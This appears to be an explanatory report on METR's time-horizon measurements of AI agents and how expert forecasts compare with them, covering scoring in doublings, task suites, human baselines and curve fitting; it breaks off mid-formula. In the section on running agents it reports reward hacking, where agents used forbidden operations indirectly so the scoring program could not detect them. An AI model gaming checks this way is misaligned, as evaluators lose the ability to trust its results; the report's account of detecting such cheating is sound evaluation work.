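# How expert forecasts of AI capability on long autonomous tasks compare with measured results

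## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it take actions as well as answer questions. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools such as a command line. It carries out each action the model selects and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. An agent works autonomously when a person writes the instructions at the start and nobody intervenes before a person or a program checks the result at the end.

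Since March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company heads and METR's own staff have made related predictions, some about the measured task length and some about its consequences.

### What makes a task long

The length of an agent's run can be measured in steps, text produced or minutes elapsed, but none of these is a good measure of how hard the job was. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything in the outside world, and one of those was a message to the wrong person. A run may also be long because the agent did badly, since repeated failure can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty.

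METR avoids this by timing people. A two-hour task is one that takes a skilled human about two hours, however long the agent spends on it. The parts of the task also have to depend on each other. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

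### Time horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the system will complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The 50% and 80% horizons are named for that probability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put this formally. Let p(t) be the probability that a given AI solves a task that takes a human time t, and assume that p falls as t grows. For any success rate q, the horizon is then

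horizon(q) = p⁻¹(q).

The time horizon is the human time at which the falling curve reaches q. METR estimates the curve from the system's successes and failures on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Because success rates fall as tasks get longer, requiring more reliability always gives a shorter horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR estimated horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a ratio of about 11, which is larger than usual. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the ratio at about four.

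A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, described the horizon in a METR note on its limitations (2026) as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not the length of time an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may need far less than eight hours to do a task that takes a person that long, and it cannot necessarily work unattended for eight hours.

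The time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs automated. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a fresh hire, and a person who already knows the code would be quicker. Horizons also vary with the kind of task. When METR applied the same method to computer work that depends on seeing the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa adds that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean that all shorter tasks can be handed to AI, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The chart also doesn't estimate how likely an AI takeover is, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out in response to people on several sides of the AI debate who had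 cited it as if it did.

### Who makes the forecasts

"Experts" covers people with very different knowledge and very different reasons to lean one way.

Published AI researchers are the largest group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. Because the sample is so broad, the enthusiasm of people who work at AI companies has less influence on the results. But Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Someone who has spent a career on one class of algorithm may have no particular view of the whole field.

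An invited panel is smaller, and its organisers choose the members. The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of LEAP. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters have a strong record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Members of the public are not chosen for expertise in AI or forecasting, but their answers show how far expert opinion has spread. All three groups answer identically worded questions, which makes LEAP unusually good for comparing their forecasts.

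It is unclear whether the superforecasters' skill carries over to AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that they earned their records on near-term events, which may be poor practice for forecasting slow, unprecedented change. The review also says that AI company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but that people in those jobs tend to be optimists about AI to begin with and need to raise money. It's hard to know how much to discount their forecasts for this without checking the predictions they made for specific dates.

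Staff at evaluators such as METR know the tasks better than anyone else and can see results before publication. METR acknowledges that a long time can pass between starting a measurement and publishing it. A near-term forecast by these staff may therefore rest on results that outsiders don't have.

Two other kinds of forecaster fall outside these groups. Scenario writers publish a detailed story of the coming years with dates attached, as in *AI 2027*. Others answer surveys that are open to anyone, such as the website AI Digest's 2025 survey on AI progress, whose results were analysed with help from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. These volunteers probably follow AI more closely than most people, so their average forecast doesn't represent any profession.

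### Medians, ranges and probabilities

Half the answers in a group lie above the median and half below. Forecasts of AI use the word in two ways. A person who is unsure when something will happen can give a median year, by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. A survey then reports the median of everyone's years. When the Forecasting Research Institute writes that "the median expert gives a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier", it means that 2030 is the median of the experts' individual median years.

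A single point doesn't show the spread of a forecast, so surveys often ask for more than one. A forecaster might also give the years by which they think the event has a 25% and a 75% chance of happening. If those judgements are well calibrated, the event should happen between the two years only about half the time, so one miss proves little. Similarly, an event given a 20% chance can happen without showing that the forecaster was wrong. The fair test is to collect many such forecasts and see whether about a fifth of the events happened.

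Grace and colleagues instead fit a smooth probability curve through three points from each respondent, then average the curves. The year when the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ from the middle respondent's 50% year, so two surveys can differ a little just because they combine answers differently.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast much more than the arithmetic does. Half of the respondents in that survey named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the date given a 50% chance was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, and the survey weights them equally.

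One of LEAP's early questions asked what share of panelists would later agree that a given scenario had happened, but the first report presented the answers as the probability of the scenario. The expected share and the probability can differ, even if everyone is 70% sure that nearly all the panel will agree. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers objected.

### Counting the error in doublings

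Time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019 by Kwa and colleagues' estimate. The difference between forecast and result is therefore a poor score, because an error of three minutes is serious when horizons are a few minutes long but negligible when they run to many hours. Percentage error is also flawed, because it penalizes forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of 4 against a result of 16 is 75% too low, while a forecast of 16 against a result of 4 is 300% too high, though both are off by a factor of four.

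Logarithms to base 2 remove both problems. The error in doublings is

error = log₂(measured value / forecast value).

The score is zero for a perfect forecast, positive when the forecast was too low, and negative when it was too high. For example, suppose a forecaster expects a 50% horizon of 4 hours by a certain date and the measured value is 16 hours. The ratio of the measured value to the forecast is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2, so the forecast was two doublings too low. If the forecast had been 16 hours and the measured value 4, the score would be −2.

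Multiplying by the doubling time turns the error into months. If horizons double every seven months, progress ran 14 months ahead of this forecaster. If they double every four months, it ran only 8 months ahead. So an error in months can be interpreted only alongside the doubling time used to calculate it, while the error in doublings needs no such assumption. When the forecast is a date, the error is already in months, and dividing by the doubling time converts it to doublings. LEAP's eighth round included both kinds of question: the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and the year in which some model would reach eight hours at 80%. If a forecast of that year proves twelve months too late, the error is three doublings at a four-month doubling time and about 1.7 at a seven-month one.

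The forecast and the measurement must refer to the same success rate. Comparing a forecast for an 80% success rate with a result measured at 50% will show an error of about two doublings, even if the forecast was accurate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the apparent error would have been more than three doublings.

A forecast that misses by less than about one doubling can't be distinguished from a perfect one, because the measurement itself is uncertain. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the error bars on a single horizon have historically been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and wider for recent models. The invented forecast of 4 hours misses the result of 16 hours by two doublings, but a forecast of 10 hours would miss by only 0.7 doublings.

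Another objection to counting in doublings is that they may not all be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each step is a tenfold rise, or 3.3 doublings. Above half an hour, difficulty rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the score is more reliable for horizons measured in hours. It is less reliable for the 80% horizons of 2025, some of which fell between 2 and 30 minutes, such as the 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

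### The benchmark, the work and the consequences

A forecast that METR's time horizon measurement will reach a certain level is about a benchmark, and is the easiest kind to check because METR publishes the results. But METR does not measure every model and asks readers not to treat its list as a complete record, so "the longest horizon by December" in practice means the longest that METR has measured.

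Forecasts of real work need a further assumption. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to software tasks that take people a month, on the condition that their results carry over to software work outside the test. A forecaster can be right about the trend and wrong about that condition, which can only be checked with evidence from workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like this to argue that influential forecasts are far too high. That argument is worth considering for forecasts of real work, though the OpenAI numbers rest on estimates of both task length and success, and they vary widely with the kind of work. It does not affect the score of a forecast that covered only the benchmark.

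Consequences such as company revenue, jobs, public concern and the speed of AI research are even further removed from benchmark results. Kwa notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways and take more human effort to rescue each time. Even within one survey, errors can differ between benchmarks and consequences. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

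Some forecasters distinguish between AI's performance on research tasks and the pace of AI progress. In a pilot study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold. They agreed that AI beating humans on a set of day-long research tasks would be weak evidence about whether this would happen, since many of them expected that result by 2027 anyway.

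## How METR turns task results into a time horizon

METR has measured time horizons on three task suites: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). Kwa and colleagues described the procedure for TH1, and TH1.1 uses the same procedure with more tasks.

### Choosing the tasks

TH1 contains 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed length of eight hours. In one, the agent must make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. The other 66 are software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is likely to hold a password. METR needed these for early models because GPT-3 fails every task in HCAST and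 RE-Bench.

One nine-minute HCAST task is to find and fix a bug in a molecular simulation's input files. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from sample files. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

Many benchmark designers keep only the problems that current models get wrong. That would spoil this measure, since a one-minute task chosen because models fail it would look as hard as an hour-long one. HCAST's designers aimed for realistic tasks, whether or not models found them hard. METR wrote 71 SWAA tasks before running any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. At least one person completed each task in the suite, which confirmed that the instructions were sufficient. METR keeps most of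 the tasks private to keep them out of the text that developers use to train models.

Each task comes with written instructions, any files the agent needs, and a program that scores the result. The fit described below requires each result to be a pass or a fail, so METR sets a threshold for tasks with a range of possible scores. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were also trying to reach. In RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

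### Timing people

A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person, called a baseliner. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired outside professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. On HCAST they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR timed its own employees on the SWAA tasks, using a web app because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours.

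METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An ordinary average would give two and a half. People's times on the same task are roughly log-normal, meaning they differ by multiples more than by fixed amounts, and a single slow attempt would raise an ordinary average a lot. The geometric mean also predicted AI agents' performance better than the ordinary average did.

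Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. Of roughly 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues exclude the rest partly because estimating how people's success depends on time would take far more attempts at each task. They also argue that many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI agents. Some people lacked the expertise, some seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more.

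Dropping failed human attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish tend to be the quick ones. This would make time horizons too low. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, or between a third and a little over half of a doubling.

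The same method gives the baseliners themselves a horizon of only around 1.5 hours, although they were paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to give up. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore does not necessarily outperform them.

Some tasks have no usable measurement of how long they take humans. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks in TH1 from similar tasks and informal test runs. In TH1.1, 29% of tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and the typical task has about four human attempts.

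METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain as little as two and a half minutes of real work. This may partly explain why tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI systems.

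### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to ability, such as the model calling its tools in the wrong format. It then runs the model on the real suite, with six independent attempts at each task (eight in the original paper) and limits on time and text. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair.

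Reviewers then look for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing what the task requires. In one RE-Bench task, for example, the agent must build a language model without using division or exponentiation. Agents sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect, though Kwa and colleagues judged the effect on their results to be small. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before settling the scores. They also check that the model did not run out of its text allowance. Scoring is automatic at first, but a horizon still depends to some extent on what the reviewers count as cheating.

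METR then weights the tasks so that an agent doesn't get full credit for the same skill many times over. The 97 HCAST tasks fall into 46 families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Fitting the curve

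For each model METR now has a list of passes and failures, each with a human time attached. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the predicted probability of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. METR fits h and b to match the weighted passes and failures as closely as possible.

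Kwa and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm in their equation, but the choice does not affect h. With base 2, b is the change per doubling of task length, and with natural logarithms it would be about 1.44 times larger. Nguyen and Fithian set the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal to a − b log₂ t, which gives the same curve with a = b log₂ h.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a good worked example. METR's first estimates put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong. These two points are enough to recover the slope:

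1. At 80% success the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386.
2. From 25 minutes to 137 minutes is log₂(137 / 25) = 2.454 doublings.
3. The slope is therefore b = 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.56.

An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings longer than GPT-5's horizon. The log-odds of success are −0.565 × 1.81 = −1.02, or a predicted success rate of about 26%. On the same curve, the predicted rate is about 66% for a one-hour task and 10% for a 32-hour one. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57, so the predicted rate falls gradually, without a sharp cutoff.

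The gradual slope also explains why METR publishes no 99% horizon. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute on this curve. Measuring it reliably would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could completely change the result.

The slope alone determines the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. A slope of 0.56 gives a ratio of about 5.5, while Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of about 11 implies a slope of roughly 0.41. Its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes against GPT-5's 25. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about one horizon and nearly right about the other for the same model.

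Some of this difference may be noise. METR has also tried giving all models the same slope, which makes the ratio identical for every model. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two versions on results held back from the fitting, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate both the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the students' answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it. This lets METR express a model's ability in hours and keeps the scores of old models from changing when a new one is added. But it relies on human time being a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI.

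Fitting the curve also requires tasks that the model fails. If a model passes almost every task, the results don't show where its success rate drops to half, so any large value of h fits nearly as well as any other. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1 are unreliable.

METR calculates error bars with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. METR randomly samples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, allowing repeats at every level. It then refits the curve to the new dataset, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The spread of the resulting time horizons gives the error bars. For GPT-5's first estimate, which METR later listed as 138 minutes, they ran from 68 to 281 minutes, or about half to twice the estimate. The bootstrap treats the human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler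 found that allowing for their uncertainty widens the error bars by 14%.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced it. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = c + g × (release date).

The slope g is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/g days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Their estimate for the 80% horizon was 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affects the trend.

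The earliest and latest models on the line give a rough check of the doubling time. GPT-2, from early 2019, has a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, which is one doubling every six months or slightly more. The fitted line has a longer doubling time, nearly seven months, because o3 sits above it.

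The trend is more certain than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy for their length, or if every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the line moves up without becoming steeper. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the doubling time, because short tasks determine the horizons of weak models and long tasks determine those of strong ones.

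METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not force the trend to be exponential. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. The exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than either.

### The change to TH1.1

By the end of 2025 the best models were solving many of the longest tasks. In TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, and tasks that were easy to pass by reward hacking.

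| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Models with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), 50% horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty in the estimates for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The long tasks matter most for the newest models, but their lengths are the least reliable in the suite, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

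The models in the table were the same for both suites, but GPT-5's time horizon rose by nearly two thirds of a doubling on the new one and GPT-4's fell by more than one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. Because the time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Anyone scoring a forecast should use the suite the forecaster had in mind, or at least say which one they used.

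METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It reran five models on the old tasks to measure the effect. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. All the changes were within the error bars, and METR attributes most of the difference between TH1 and TH1.1 to changes in the tasks and to chance.

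### TH2 and the tasks beside it

Even the enlarged suite was close to saturation, the point at which models solve too many of the tasks for the results to distinguish between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) attributed the problem to the original tasks, most of which took contractors eight hours or less.

Timing people on longer tasks is very expensive. If METR wanted two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, before counting the cost of writing the tasks. Each attempt would take four full working days, and failed attempts would not count toward the geometric mean.

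*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced TH2. METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review.

Estimated task lengths can distort the trend as well as individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues found a case of this in their original work when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. Annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with 2024 models. The likely reason is that the annotators underestimated how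 long contractors need for the easiest tasks. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so this lowered their horizons the most and made the later rise look steeper. Errors in the estimates for very long tasks would instead distort the horizons of the newest models. Estimates that are too long would make those models look too capable and progress look too fast, and estimates that are too short would have the opposite effect.

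METR also tested work that no program can score, choosing tasks that bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

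The gap may exist because time horizon suites consist of the kind of task on which reinforcement learning works best. Developers improve models partly with this method, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. It works best when a computer can do the scoring, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where people may not know for months whether the choice was right.

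### Why the design matters for what the number means

METR writes self-contained tasks so that people and agents start from the same position. Neither has seen the code before, spoken to the client or attended earlier meetings. If a task depended on such knowledge, the time it took would vary greatly depending on who did it.

Kwa and colleagues measured this variation by timing maintainers and outside contractors as they fixed real faults in one of METR's own code repositories. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could use it. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The ratios come from only four comparisons, all in one repository, so they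 are better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

The same experiment gives a reason to prefer newcomers' completion times, because the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One repair, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed at it in all of roughly 30 attempts. The contractors and the models had trouble for different reasons, though. Contractors were often unfamiliar with the project's tools, while the models were familiar with them but struggled with how the whole codebase fitted together.

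METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured task lengths, but their lack of background lengthens them. Nobody has measured the two effects well enough to say how far they cancel out.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the small and unrepresentative sample of baseliners, and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The sample is small, at about four attempts per task. But if the baseliners are unusually fast, the horizons are too low, and a bias of the same size on every task would not change the doubling time. A bias that varies with task length would be more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, for example, the long tasks would look too short, and progress would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler says this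 is the one bias he could not test, and he has asked METR for the data.

Witkin's other objection is that the tasks are contrived, and here METR largely agrees about the facts. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work:

- A program does the scoring, which favours tasks with a definite answer.
- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Time, money and computing power are rarely scarce.
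- A single mistake is seldom fatal.
- Nothing in the environment changes unless the agent changes it.

To see how much this matters, they rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including several from this list. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, which is some evidence that the trend carries over to messier work even though the horizon itself doesn't. But every task in that comparison was scored automatically, so even the messiest were tidy compared with ordinary work.

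## What the measurements show and how precise they are

On these tidy tasks, the longest 50% horizon in METR's records has grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to as much as 27 hours for the public models of November 2026. The table lists some of the leading models in between. METR published the TH1.1 values up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and its interval comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The 27-hour figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues. For o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 80% figures are the TH1 values that tdo and The Decoder reported at the time. A dash marks a missing figure.

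| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | TH1 | 2 seconds | — | under 1 second |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | — |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 20 min (TH1) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 25 min (TH1) |
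| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 27 min (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 5 to 66 h | a little over 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | TH1.1 | beyond the suite's reliable range | — | — |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | TH2 | up to 27 h | — | — |

The 80% horizon rose much less than the 50% horizon during 2025. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, the 50% horizon on TH1 rose from 94 to 289 minutes (1.6 doublings), while the 80% horizon rose from 20 to 27 minutes (0.4 doublings). Some of that gap may come from the method. METR explains in its note on limitations that the two figures are not fully independent, because a single two-parameter curve has to fit both ends of the data. If a model improves at tasks well beyond its 50% horizon, the best-fitting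 curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. When METR combined TH1 figures for the oldest models with TH1.1 figures for the rest, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as on TH1 alone.

The suites give different doubling times for recent years. For models since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 165 days on TH1 (95% interval 129 to 211) and 131 days on TH1.1 (107 to 161). For models since 2024, it found 109 days on TH1 and 89 on TH1.1. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days).

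These differences become large as they compound. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, a 131-day doubling time by 6.9, and a 3.6-month doubling time by 10.

The doubling time shortened around 2024. On TH1 alone, it falls from 196 days to 109 as the starting date moves forward. The November 2026 figure of 110 days, or 3.6 months, is shorter than the earlier figures of seven months and a little over four, but it adds little evidence that progress keeps speeding up. METR had already measured roughly the same pace in January. The 110 days lies inside the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 and is longer than the 89 days for models since 2024.

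Combining horizons from different task suites is an even worse way to estimate the pace. The horizon was 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 in February 2026 and 27 hours on TH2 nine months later. That is only 1.2 doublings, or one every 7.7 months, which looks like a sharp slowdown. If the horizon had instead doubled every 3.6 months up to November, it would have been just under 5 hours in February, at the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Most likely, either TH1.1 overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon or TH2's tasks are harder for their length, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

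### Work that needs judgement

According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The models did much worse on tasks requiring judgement. They designed no useful evaluations and scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but these tasks have no time horizon, so nobody can measure in months how far performance on them lags.

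A count of zero useful evaluations is also a poor measure of progress, because models could go from hopeless to nearly useful without changing it. Saturated benchmarks have the opposite problem of not registering improvement at the top of the scale.

Part of the difference comes from how the work is graded. In earlier research, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program checks it. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the addition of more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

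### Why the newest estimates are the least precise

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the same suite span about two. At 131 days per doubling, 3.7 doublings is 16 months of progress, so on this evidence alone Opus 4.6 could be unremarkable or more than a year ahead of the trend.

The upper end is so uncertain because the model passes most of the suite. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* breaks down the results by task length. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information, although those tasks make up more than a third of the suite. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The post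 recommends adding tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, on the day it added Mythos Preview to the chart.

With so few informative tasks, choices in the analysis that once made no difference start to matter. The clearest case is a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. The software was supposed to find the curve that best fitted each model's passes and failures. It instead maximized something of the form

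10 × (fit to the data) − b²,

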